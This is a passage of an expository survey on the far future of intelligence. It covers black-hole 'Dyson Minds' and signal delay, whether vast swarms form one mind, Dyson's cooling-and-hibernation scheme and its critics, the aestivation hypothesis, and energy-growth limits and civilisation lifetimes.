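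Sandberg expects the top level to feel as if it were acting in real time, because the levels below would already have done most of the processing. The only evidence for this comes from brains, where the slowest processes take a few hundred times as long as the fastest. In Zeus, a cycle at the top would last 60 billion times as long as one at the bottom. Such a hierarchy is physically possible, but nobody knows whether the top level would have a single point of view.

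Sandberg uses the same idea to answer the claim that very fast civilisations would ignore the outside world because it would seem frozen to them. A civilisation of fast individuals can be arbitrarily slow as a whole, so it could still deal with the universe at a convenient pace. It is less clear whether the individuals would take part, since a collective decision that took one year would last a million subjective years for a member sped up a million times.

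### Minds around black holes

In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical machine intelligences that draw their power from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that whether such a system works as one intelligence may depend more on signal delay than on total power. The delays would be about ten minutes around a Sun-like star, but could last from days to years around a giant black hole.

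The more power a black hole gives off, the farther away computers must be to stay cool, because matter falling into the hole shines brightly and heats anything nearby. Around a hole of a million solar masses that shines at about the highest steady rate, a computer would have to be about one parsec (3.26 light years) away to stay at 300 K. The hole at the centre of our galaxy is much fainter, so computers there could stay that cool at about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which light covers in 14 hours.

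The workshop's main example is a swarm one parsec in radius around a black hole of ten million solar masses. Light takes about 3.3 years to travel from the centre to the swarm, and each orbit takes about 30,000 years. A message between opposite sides would take at least 6.5 years, so sending one and receiving a reply would take at least 13. If a human-like mind filled the swarm and kept all its parts synchronised, it would take about 5.6 million years to experience one subjective day.

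A physical courier may deliver large amounts of data faster than a radio signal. Curtis and colleagues consider a radio channel one gigahertz wide, which could carry a few gigabits a second. At that rate, ten terabytes take up to a day to send, and a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) takes tens of thousands of years, about as long as one orbit. A courier could carry the zettabyte on a memory device and deliver it while flying past, though urgent messages would still travel as signals. A thousand parallel channels would make radio a thousand times faster, so the amount of data that justifies a courier depends on how many channels the builders can power.

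Orbital motion also carries each node's data around the black hole. A swarm could hold the data in one place by having each node pass it to the node behind. This would keep related information together, but transmission and error correction would use a large share of the swarm's power.

Like Sandberg, the participants expected several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would run the collectors and radiators, a few slower coordinators would manage each ring of the swarm, and a global synchroniser would connect the rings if the mind needed to be coherent. Over time, the slow layers might shape the goals of the fast ones.

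The report describes this approach as "map locally, reduce rarely". In parallel computing, "map" means working on many pieces of a problem separately and "reduce" means combining the results. An evolutionary algorithm suits this pattern because each region can try many solutions, keep the best, and exchange them with other regions when their orbits bring them close together. If one node fails, the others keep working.

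Another option is to use specialised programs that work alone for long periods and only occasionally share results. Curtis and colleagues note that this wouldn't be ideal for anyone who wanted a single coherent mind. The methods that work best under long delays also allow the parts to diverge.

### One mind or many

The workshop distinguished coherent Dyson Minds, whose parts remain bound together as one entity, from incoherent ones, which are more like ecosystems of cooperating and competing agents. Building a coherent mind could take tens of thousands of years, which would require extraordinary continuity of purpose. A designed swarm could still break up into rivals, and a swarm that nobody planned as a mind could become coherent, partly because its members would have to coordinate their orbits to avoid collisions.

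One way to count minds is by their behaviour. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests that digital minds in close communication might gradually merge, and describes a "group mind" as one that pursues aligned objectives without destructive competition. By that standard, a layered swarm that made central decisions slowly but effectively could count as one mind even if its members had separate experiences.

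A group that acts as a single agent need not have a single consciousness. Most philosophers accept that corporations, courts and states can be agents, but Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that such groups aren't conscious. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another. In the theory's standard form, when one system lies inside another, only the more integrated of the two can be conscious. If the fast members of a giant swarm were each more tightly integrated than the whole, then under this theory the swarm would contain many conscious minds but have no overall one.

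Several theories of consciousness require the parts of a mind to influence one another in both directions. In *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathon Sendall (2025) argues that, on any such theory, a mind stays unified only if the slowest essential round trip of signals between its parts fits within a "coherence window". If the trip takes too long, unity fails by "timeout", even though every part still works. Two separate groups of parts might each meet this condition, so hardware that had supported one subject could come to support two.

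Sendall estimates that a unified mind could be at most roughly 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres wide if its time window is 100 to 500 milliseconds, as in living brains. Sandberg's figure falls within that range, but the agreement is weak evidence because both estimates start from human timing. Nobody knows what window a machine mind would have. If the window lengthens as the mind slows down, a parsec-wide mind could be unified. The limit also depends on the theory of consciousness, since a small core might be enough for consciousness, with the rest of the swarm serving as tools or memory.

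Sandberg supports his view by noting that split-brain patients still experience themselves as one person, even though surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that a thinker in one half has no immediate way to tell itself apart from a thinker in the other, because both perceive and control the same body. This argument doesn't carry over easily to a swarm, because clusters light years apart would have their own sensors and machinery, and each could readily tell itself from the others.

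A swarm may not contain an exact number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, describe a mind spread over many bodies, based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. They argue that it is neither definitely one person nor definitely many. A swarm whose parts exchanged some thoughts constantly and others once a century might be a similar borderline case.

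Distance makes unity harder to maintain, however it is defined. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that colonies can't share a single culture once signals between them take a large part of a lifetime, or longer than cultures take to change. A species spread over many stars would then be a collection of civilisations with a common origin. This limit is less strict for slow minds. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would take 80,000 years to live 80 subjective years, nearly as long as light takes to cross the galaxy.

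Curtis and colleagues suggest that a coherent mind might have no maximum size if its architecture could adapt to ever longer delays. But the expansion of the universe sets a limit, because slowing down can't help if a signal never arrives. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) considers a civilisation that spreads from galaxy to galaxy. If it expands faster than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it finally occupies can never reach home. Sandberg noted that wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space, would remove such limits, but nobody knows whether they can exist.

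The workshop didn't settle how often the parts of a swarm would have to exchange results to count as one mind. Its report suggests that coherent Dyson Minds might be conscious under some architectures, but gives no test to identify them. The participants are considering a "Dyson Minds Simulator" to model hardware, algorithms, power and delays together. Such a program could estimate how long a design would take to reach a joint decision, but researchers would still need a theory of consciousness to work out how many conscious minds the design contained.

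## Slowing down or waiting as the universe cools

A slower machine can be larger and waste less energy on each step. In 1979 Dyson asked whether slowing down could also let a civilisation live for ever on a limited supply of energy. The radiation that fills the universe gets colder as space expands, so minds that didn't need biological bodies could keep lowering their temperature. A more recent proposal is to stop thinking altogether until the universe is very cold, and only then spend the energy.

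### Thinking at lower temperatures

Dyson's argument starts from what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose a living creature is copied quantum state by quantum state, with every energy in the copy and the temperature of its surroundings multiplied by the same factor. According to the hypothesis, the copy is alive and has the same experiences as the original, but its speed is multiplied by that factor too. At half the temperature, a thought that takes the original one second would take the copy two.

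Dyson's hypothesis is plausible because in quantum mechanics a system changes at a rate proportional to its energy, but he admitted that no experiment could yet test it. He was comparing a series of snakes, each built for a different temperature, rather than one snake as it gets cold. A chilled snake slows down much more steeply than the hypothesis predicts, because its body suits a warmer temperature.

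If the hypothesis is true, a creature's subjective time u depends on its temperature T over the whole of its life:

u = f ∫ T dt.

The integral adds up temperature over outside time, and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. A creature at 300 K therefore has one "moment of consciousness" every second, and a creature at 3 K has one every 100 seconds.

Dyson measured a creature's complexity, Q, by the number of bits of entropy it produces in each moment. A person who gives off 200 watts at 300 K has a Q of about 10²³, and humanity as a whole about 10³³. The energy needed to get rid of each bit is proportional to temperature, as in the Landauer limit, and so is the number of moments per second. The power a creature needs therefore depends on the square of its temperature:

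P = k f Q T².

At half the temperature, it thinks half as fast but uses only a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half the energy. Suppose a civilisation lives each subjective year at half the temperature of the year before. If the first year uses one unit of energy, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units,

however many years follow. Each year takes twice as much outside time as the last, but nobody living through it would notice.

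### Why Dyson needed hibernation

This scheme fails because the civilisation also has to get rid of its heat. Dyson calculated that even the best possible radiator, a very thin gas of electrons, radiates power in proportion to the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat the civilisation produces to a quarter, but the heat it can radiate to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, it would produce heat faster than it could radiate it.

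That minimum temperature is about (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K, where N is the number of electrons in the radiator. Dyson took N as 10⁴², the number in the Earth's biosphere, which gives humanity a minimum of 10⁻²¹ K. At that temperature humanity would need only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watts. But using energy at any fixed rate, however small, eventually exhausts a finite supply. The civilisation could lower its minimum temperature by becoming simpler, but it would eventually become too simple to be intelligent.

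Dyson's solution was for the civilisation to hibernate, thinking for part of the time and sleeping for the rest while its radiators keep working. If it is awake for a fraction g of the time, its average power is k f Q g T². When g falls in proportion to T, heat production falls with the cube of the temperature, as fast as the radiators' capacity does.

He then let both g and T fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The average speed of thought is proportional to gT, or t^(−3/4), so subjective age, its sum over time, grows without end as t^(1/4). Power is proportional to gT², or t^(−9/8), which falls fast enough to keep the total energy finite. Any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 would work in place of 3/8. With a smaller exponent the total energy would be infinite, and with a larger one the subjective age would be finite.

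For the subjective age to double, the universe must become 2⁴, or 16, times older. The table gives the schedule for a society that starts now at 300 K, when the universe is 13.8 billion years old.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature when awake | Share of time awake | Subjective age (now = 1) | Share of all energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | 300 K | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 221 billion | 106 K | 35% | 2 | 29% |
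| 3.5 trillion | 38 K | 12.5% | 4 | 50% |
| 57 trillion | 13 K | 4% | 8 | 65% |

Dyson's formula calculates subjective age as if the society had followed this schedule since the Big Bang, which would already have given it 55 billion years of thought. The first doubling of that age takes 207 billion years of outside time.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need 6 × 10³⁰ joules for all future time, about as much as the Sun radiates in eight hours. (The Sun actually radiates that much in about four and a half hours, but his inputs were rough.) The energy in a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

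A civilisation that lived for ever with a fixed amount of memory would have to forget the past to make room for the present, which Dyson called "highly unsatisfactory". The capacity of a digital memory is limited by its number of atoms. He suggested analogue records instead, such as the angle between two stars, which could be measured more precisely as the stars moved apart. The capacity of such a memory would grow only with the logarithm of time, so the civilisation could keep adding permanent knowledge, but more and more slowly.

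### A universe that stops getting colder

Dyson assumed that the expansion of the universe would keep slowing down. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that it was speeding up, driven by what is now called dark energy. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, energy that fills space evenly and doesn't thin out as space expands.

Dyson's plan was for a universe in which new galaxies would always be coming into view, but the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman worked out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that galaxies would disappear from view if the expansion were accelerating. Within about 150 billion years, the expansion will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster by a factor of more than 5,000, and in a little over two trillion years nobody here will be able to detect it. The civilisation could then use only the energy already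 within its reach.

An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature. Beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, space recedes so fast that light from there can never reach us. The horizon gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole does, at a constant temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A body can't shed heat into surroundings warmer than itself, and refrigeration doesn't remove this limit. A civilisation couldn't use the radiation as an energy source either, because keeping something colder than the radiation would take more energy than could be recovered by letting the radiation warm it.

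Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. The limit is still very high. By Dyson's formula, humanity at the minimum temperature would use about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per subjective second, so his 6 × 10³⁰ joules would last for up to 5 × 10⁴² subjective years. Krauss and Starkman accepted that their limits may be "of more philosophical than practical" interest, since the decay of matter might become important much sooner.

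### The alarm clock

Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation would fail even in a universe that kept cooling for ever. A sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, which must run for longer and longer on less and less energy. Dyson's limits on living things also apply to a clock made of matter, which has some minimum complexity and so can't run at an arbitrarily low temperature. Every clock also breaks eventually, and a sleeping civilisation couldn't repair it.

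*The Fate of Life in the Universe* (1999), a *Scientific American* article, describes a clock that needs no power while it waits. Two small balls drift slowly towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. The slower they move, the longer the civilisation sleeps. But in quantum mechanics a ball can't have an exact position and an exact speed at once, so each ball's position becomes less certain as it drifts. The smallest possible uncertainty after a time t is roughly √(ħt/m), where m is the ball's mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a one-gram ball this is less than a micrometre after 30 billion years, but about 30 kilometres after 3 × 10³² years, so the balls would probably miss.

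Heavier balls would stay on course for longer, though a finite supply of matter limits their mass. Krauss and Starkman acknowledged that some other clock might avoid the quantum limit. Nobody had proposed one that could wake a sleeper reliably for ever on a finite amount of energy, but that does not prove that no such clock can exist.

Their more general objection is that a finite amount of matter, kept within a fixed space, has a finite number of possible states, so a mind made from it can have only so many different thoughts before it starts repeating them. Reversible computing would let the mind go on reshuffling the same information, but learning would still take energy. They wrote that an endless life of repeated thoughts might be nirvana, but doubted that it would count as living.

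### Dyson's analogue reply

Dyson enjoyed the attack, and the three physicists argued by email for two years. In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) concluded that both sides could be right because they had assumed different kinds of life. He accepted that digital life, which stores information in separate states like the ones and zeros of a computer, must eventually die. This is because a digital device always has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next, and it can't change state once the temperature falls far below that gap.

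Dyson's alternative was the Black Cloud from the astronomer Fred Hoyle's 1957 novel, a living cloud of dust grains that communicate through electric and magnetic forces. Dyson said that if he had to choose, he would "go for the black cloud every time". The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain rises with the cloud's width to the power of 3/2. If the cloud becomes 100 times wider, each grain has 1,000 times as many states, enough for about ten more bits of memory. The energy levels also get closer together, so the cloud can keep changing at ever lower temperatures.

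The reply answers the argument about a fixed number of states if such a cloud could live. Nobody knows whether it could, an objection Krauss raised in Dennis Overbye's (2002) *New York Times* article on the dispute, *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*. Signal delay is also a problem for an expanding cloud, because its grains take longer to exchange messages as they move apart.

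The reply doesn't help in an accelerating universe, because an analogue mind can't shed heat below the minimum temperature either. Overbye reports that Dyson agreed with the gloomy conclusion for that case and still disputed it only for a universe that doesn't accelerate. Dyson remained hopeful because the observations might be wrong and our descendants might move galaxies closer together before those galaxies disappeared.

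### Infinite time before a collapse

The physicist Frank Tipler looked instead for endless life in a universe that stops expanding and collapses. A collapsing universe gets hotter, so minds in it could think faster and faster. In *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, Rüdiger Vaas (2006) summarises Tipler's idea that a civilisation that had spread through the whole universe could steer the collapse and draw enough energy from it to live for an infinite subjective time before the end.

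Dyson had already considered this case in 1979 and found it impossible. If τ is the time left before the end, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3). A civilisation that kept to this temperature would think faster and faster, but its remaining subjective time would be proportional to τ^(1/3) and therefore finite. The last thousandth of the outside time would contain a tenth of the subjective time. The civilisation would also need infinite energy, because its power use would rise as the square of the temperature.

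To have infinitely many thoughts, the civilisation would have to heat up at least as fast as 1/τ, which takes even more energy. Tipler's proposal therefore depends on an unlimited supply of energy. He hoped to get it by making the universe collapse unevenly, so that some directions became hotter than others and engines could run on the difference. Dyson assumed a uniform collapse, so his calculation doesn't rule this out. But no atom or nucleus would survive the final heat, so the minds would have to be made of something else.

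Vaas also describes an argument by John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik that a slowly expanding universe might offer a similar supply. If the universe expanded even very slightly faster in some directions than in others, tidal forces would create temperature differences, which Barrow and Hervik thought could power a computer indefinitely.

### What recent measurements of dark energy change

The minimum temperature depends on dark energy staying constant, and recent measurements have made this less certain. In March 2025 the DESI galaxy survey published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with other observations, they favoured dark energy that has been weakening over time. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team included, short of the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery. Tamara Davis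 (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, still names the cosmological constant, a form of dark energy that does not change, as the leading candidate.

If dark energy faded away completely, the expansion could slow down again and the minimum temperature would disappear. Dyson's plan could then be considered again, but the objections about alarm clocks and finite memory would still apply. In other models that Vaas reviews, dark energy might turn negative and make the universe collapse, as Tipler needed, or grow until it tore everything apart, including atomic nuclei.

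The measurements can't yet show which of these futures will happen. They trace how dark energy behaved over the past several billion years, but the schemes discussed here depend on what it does over trillions of years. A weakening trend could stop at a lower constant value, in which case the universe would still have a minimum temperature, though a lower one.

### Sleeping until energy goes further

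Dyson's civilisation slows down gradually and hibernates for longer and longer periods. Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed one long dormant period at the start. They called this aestivation, after animals that sleep through the summer heat. A civilisation would gather resources, lie dormant until the universe had cooled, and then use its stored energy for computation. They offered this as one explanation of why astronomers see no aliens.

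The claimed benefit follows from the Landauer limit. Erasing a bit at 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K takes about 10³⁰ times less energy than at today's 3 K, so the same energy erases 10³⁰ times as many bits. At that rate, the mass of the Earth converted to energy could power more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that the background will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, after which waiting brings no further gain. Without a minimum, waiting longer would always bring more gain, so a perfectly patient civilisation might never wake up.

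The aestivation hypothesis needs six assumptions. It assumes that some civilisations matured much earlier than ours, can expand over large regions of space, have solved their coordination problems, and can hold their territory against others. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to aestivate, and that a sleeping civilisation is almost invisible. The paper proposing the hypothesis describes early maturity and expansion as likely, but coordination and defence as hard to judge. Coordination matters because a single impatient group could wake early and start using up resources. The sleepers would leave machines running to guard against such groups and against newcomers.

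The full gain of 10³⁰ is also unrealistic, because a working civilisation warms itself. The faster it uses energy, the hotter it gets and the fewer bits it can erase in total. The table shows the paper's results for a civilisation the size of a supercluster, with a radius of about 160 million light years, that converts all its ordinary matter to energy at different rates. The first row shows the same energy spent at today's background temperature, for comparison.

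| Working temperature | Time taken (years) | Bits erased | Gain over 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | – | 6 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 400,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | About 10¹³² | 2 × 10¹¹⁵ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

(The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the second row. That must be a slip, since it would be fewer bits than the civilisation could erase today, and the paper's own power and temperature give 2.5 × 10⁹⁰.)

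The second row assumes that protons decay after about 10³³ years, destroying the civilisation's matter, which limits the gain to a few hundred thousand at most. The paper describes the third row as more realistic than the fourth, because below 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. It estimates that the background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. In the last row, the civilisation would have to wait about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to shed the heat.

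### Patience and the ability to pause

A trillion-year wait seems pointless to anyone who prefers rewards soon. Economists describe this preference with a discount rate, the percentage by which a reward loses value for each year of delay. Even a tiny rate would rule out aestivation if it applied to outside time. A rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or half a penny per century on every million pounds, would be enough to offset a 10³⁰-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years.

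Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind able to pause, such as a software mind, wouldn't experience the wait, even if it lasted a trillion years. If discounting follows subjective time, the delay doesn't reduce the reward's value. They add that an old civilisation might have little left to learn from the present universe, so it would miss little by pausing. Some philosophers also hold that discounting makes sense for goods that money can buy but not for wellbeing.

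A civilisation that sleeps through the wait doesn't grow impatient, but it can still lose everything to an accident, an invasion or a fault in its machines. By the same arithmetic, waiting for the full gain is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of total loss stays below about one in 20 billion. The authors expect mature civilisations to have minimised such dangers, and they cite a result that a system which slowly keeps adding backup copies has some chance of lasting for ever. They also accept that a young species which might still destroy itself has good reason to discount the far future.

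The argument about pausing would apply to any large reward that takes a long time to arrive, such as the result of an interstellar voyage, so it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics of computing.

### Why there may be no reason to wait

Charles Bennett, who had shown how to make computing reversible, challenged the claimed gain with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that a civilisation uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of it can erase one bit of memory, whatever the background temperature.

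They first built a simple model in which Sandberg and colleagues would be right. The civilisation has a memory full of random bits and a store that supplies energy but can't absorb entropy, and the background around it gets colder. The entropy from each erased bit can only go into the background, so the Landauer limit applies and the civilisation can erase more bits if it waits for the background to cool.

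Real stores of energy differ because most matter today is far from equilibrium and can absorb a great deal of entropy. For example, two blocks of material might start at 400 K and 100 K, each needing 500 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine running on the temperature difference can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder block. The machine can run until both blocks reach 250 K, erasing about 2 × 10²⁵ bits. Because no heat goes into the sky, that number would be the same today or in a trillion years.

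Erasing these bits now also does not reduce what the civilisation can do later. The blocks still hold all their energy, and at 250 K they are still much warmer than the sky. Using that temperature difference is the only step that benefits from waiting. The civilisation could erase another 8 × 10²⁷ bits today, with the background at 3 K, or about 10⁵⁸ if it waited for the minimum temperature.

The civilisation could postpone even that step. Bennett and colleagues suggest building a large insulated container to trap some of today's background radiation. It could then run engines between its warm matter and the container, putting the entropy into the trapped radiation instead of radiating it into space. It could repeat this as long as it could find material for more containers.

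They conclude that until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature, it gains nothing by waiting and has good reason to stay active. Stars are losing negentropy to space, and a civilisation that wanted to save it would have to stop them burning or capture their light. Sandberg and colleagues had thought that a dormant civilisation could safely let the stars burn, because fusion turns less than a thousandth of a star's mass into energy. Letting them burn looks much more wasteful when the loss is measured in negentropy instead of energy.

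The same reasoning applies to any activity that uses up negentropy, including moving stars to make art. It also answers the argument that computers make fewer errors in a colder universe, because a civilisation can cool its computers today and, with ideal equipment, recover the negentropy used for cooling when it lets them warm up again.

In principle, once all accessible matter is in equilibrium, the number of further erasures possible still rises in inverse proportion to the background temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. In the example of the two blocks, this last stage accounts for nearly all the computing the civilisation will ever do. But the later gain gives the civilisation no reason to stay inactive until then, so it does not explain why the universe might be full of quiet, dormant civilisations.

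Even the late gain is uncertain, because both papers treat the background as an unlimited heat sink. Bennett and colleagues point out that a civilisation can reach only a limited number of the background's photons, which might undermine both arguments. Photons could also have a tiny mass. Experiments show only that this mass is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, and radiation at the minimum temperature would carry far less energy than that.

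Sandberg confirmed by email to his critics, Bennett and colleagues, that they had summarised his argument fairly, and he and his co-authors helped them turn it into a model. Bennett and colleagues caution that this help shouldn't be taken as agreement with the model. The help also came before they published their criticism, so it isn't a reply.

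## Estimating how old and how widespread advanced civilisations are likely to be

Physical limits don't show when civilisations will approach them, or how many already have. Some writers estimate this by projecting humanity's growth forward. Others reason from how long civilisations last, or from the fact that humanity exists now and has seen no clear signs of other civilisations.

### Projecting growth

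Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use would have to grow by a factor of 2 × 10¹³ to match the Sun. If it grows by a fraction g every year, the time needed is

t = ln(2 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g).

At 2 per cent a year, roughly the present rate, this comes to a little over 1,500 years. At 30 per cent it is about 117 years, and at 0.1 per cent about 31,000.

The growth rate matters far more than the size of the target. If the Sun were ten times brighter, energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would take only another 116 years to match its output. With the Sun at its actual brightness, cutting the growth rate to 1 per cent would add 1,500 years.

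In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculated when steady growth would reach a series of physical limits. The table is derived from their figures.

| Limit | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all the sunlight that strikes the Earth | 910 years | 300 years | 61 years |
| Waste heat warms the Earth to 100 °C | 1,000 years | 330 years | 67 years |
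| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 years | 680 years | 147 years |
| Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 years | 1,020 years | 204 years |
| Expansion would have to outrun light | 4,360 years | 1,340 years | 237 years |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is a fuel for nuclear fusion. The oceans hold over 20 million times as much energy in deuterium as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium, yet growth of 15 per cent a year would exhaust it in under 150 years. (The boiling dates are slightly late, because the paper starts from 255 K, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 K brings the date forward by about 70 years at 1 per cent growth.)

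The 15 per cent column is based on AI's electricity use, which Nachtrieb and Smith report has grown by 15 per cent a year for five years and reached 1.5 per cent of the world's total in 2024. Their figure appears to cover all data centres, whatever they run. The column applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use, but limiting it to data centres makes little difference. Starting from about 5 × 10¹⁰ watts, data centres growing at 15 per cent a year would match the Sun's output in 244 years instead of 204.

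The weak point is the assumption that such a rate could last for two centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that might slow AI's growth, including energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training text. Construction is another obstacle, because taking Jupiter apart would use 800 years of the Sun's output. A civilisation growing this fast would have to build a much thinner swarm from less material.

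The last row of the table comes from geometry. A civilisation that fills a sphere of radius X can increase its power at a rate r only if the radius grows at a speed of rX/3, because volume depends on the cube of the radius. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

X = 3c / r.

At 1 per cent a year, the sphere then has a radius of 300 light years, in a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. Kardashev's projection that 1 per cent growth would reach the output of 10¹¹ stars in 5,800 years cannot be right, because even light would need far longer to reach that many stars.

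On Earth, waste heat would cause trouble much sooner. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model a planet that radiates away both the sunlight it absorbs and its inhabitants' waste heat. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released. By their formula, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 10 °C after about 680 years of growth at 1 per cent, or 340 years at 2 per cent. They conclude that a planet like ours would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth.

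Solar power would only delay the warming, because panels add heat if they are darker than the ground they cover. Perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30 per cent of its light would add at least 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collect. If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, the delay is about 120 years. A civilisation must therefore move its energy use into space, stop increasing it or collapse.

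### Scenarios that don't start from growth

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses a planning method common in business and government, which describes several consistent futures without choosing between them. It starts with basic options for society 1,000 years from now. Resources might be scarce or plentiful; power might belong to one person, a few, everyone or nobody; and society might be hierarchical or not, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The paper then does the same for technology, removes self-contradictory combinations and merges similar ones until ten scenarios remain. For each, it works out what people would need and what technology would supply it.

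Energy use has levelled off in five of the ten scenarios, swings between growth and collapse in one, and is still growing in four. It ranges from a twentieth to about 17,000 times today's level. It grows at close to Kardashev's 1 per cent in only one scenario, where a civilisation of posthuman AI transforms the other planets, builds parts of a Dyson sphere and leaves the Earth to humans. At the same rate, that civilisation's energy use would take another 2,100 years to match the Sun's output.

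Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign no probabilities, so one scenario in ten doesn't mean a 10 per cent chance. Their method also builds in an assumption about growth. They fix energy use at 75 gigajoules per person per year, which is enough for a good life today and about what the average person now uses. Their civilisations can therefore use more energy only by having more people. A society that spends most of its energy on computing might use more without a larger population.

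A companion paper with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), treats the Kardashev scale as an upper limit, not a path that civilisations follow. In the ten scenarios, energy use and territory don't grow together. One civilisation reaches the edge of the solar system on about three times today's energy use.

The companion paper also shows how unreliable growth rates for energy use have been. Eleven years after Kardashev assumed 1 per cent a year, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used 7 per cent, which fitted the data of the time. At that rate, humanity's energy use would have matched the Sun's output after about 450 years. Growth has since slowed to around 2 per cent. Every extrapolated date assumes a constant rate for centuries, but the rate has changed greatly within a lifetime. If energy use stayed flat for a century while technology kept improving, there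 would be little reason to believe the extrapolation.

### Why long-lived civilisations are over-represented

Another approach ignores energy and considers only how long civilisations last. Suppose that of every 100 civilisations, 99 last 1,000 years and one lasts a million. The 99 exist for 99,000 years between them and the single survivor for 1,000,000. If civilisations have been appearing at a steady rate for long enough, the long-lived kind makes up

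1,000,000 / 1,099,000 = 91%

of those that exist at any moment. The result depends on how rare the survivors are. If only one in 100,000 lasted a million years, they would make up about 1 per cent.

The astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of civilisations can hide this effect. In its simplest form it is N = ΓL, where Γ is the rate at which civilisations appear and L is their average lifetime. In the example, L is 10,990 years, although no civilisation lasts anywhere near that long.

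Astronomers would be more likely to find a long-lived civilisation than a short-lived one. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares this to an old forest, where trees that live over 1,000 years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow but 10 per cent of those standing. The paper assumes that a civilisation's yearly risk of ending does not change with age, and that its chance of being found is proportional to its lifetime. The civilisations that astronomers find would then last twice as long, on average, as civilisations in general.

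In this model, the chance that a newly found civilisation is older than ours is e^(−A/τ), where A is our age and τ is the mean lifetime. If we count our age from when we began sending radio signals, about 100 years ago, the chance is 37 per cent for a mean lifetime of 100 years and 90 per cent for one of 1,000 years.

Nobody knows the mean lifetime of civilisations, and our survival so far shows only that one has lasted at least this long. Kipping and colleagues combined this with starting probabilities meant to be as uninformative as possible. They found that first contact would probably be with a civilisation older than ours if the mean lifetime could plausibly be more than about 2.7 times our present age.

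This conclusion could reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged. Kipping and colleagues doubt that they would, because hiding takes deliberate effort. But civilisations might become harder to detect without trying to hide. In three of the scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, technology has spread through the solar system while the Earth's atmosphere looks the same as it did before farming.

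### Signs that outlast their makers

A technosignature is any sign of technology that astronomers could detect from afar. In *The Case for Technosignatures*, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argue that the Earth may be a poor guide to how long technology lasts, because technology can outlive both its creators and their star. The Voyager space probes, for example, could survive for millions of years even if humanity doesn't.

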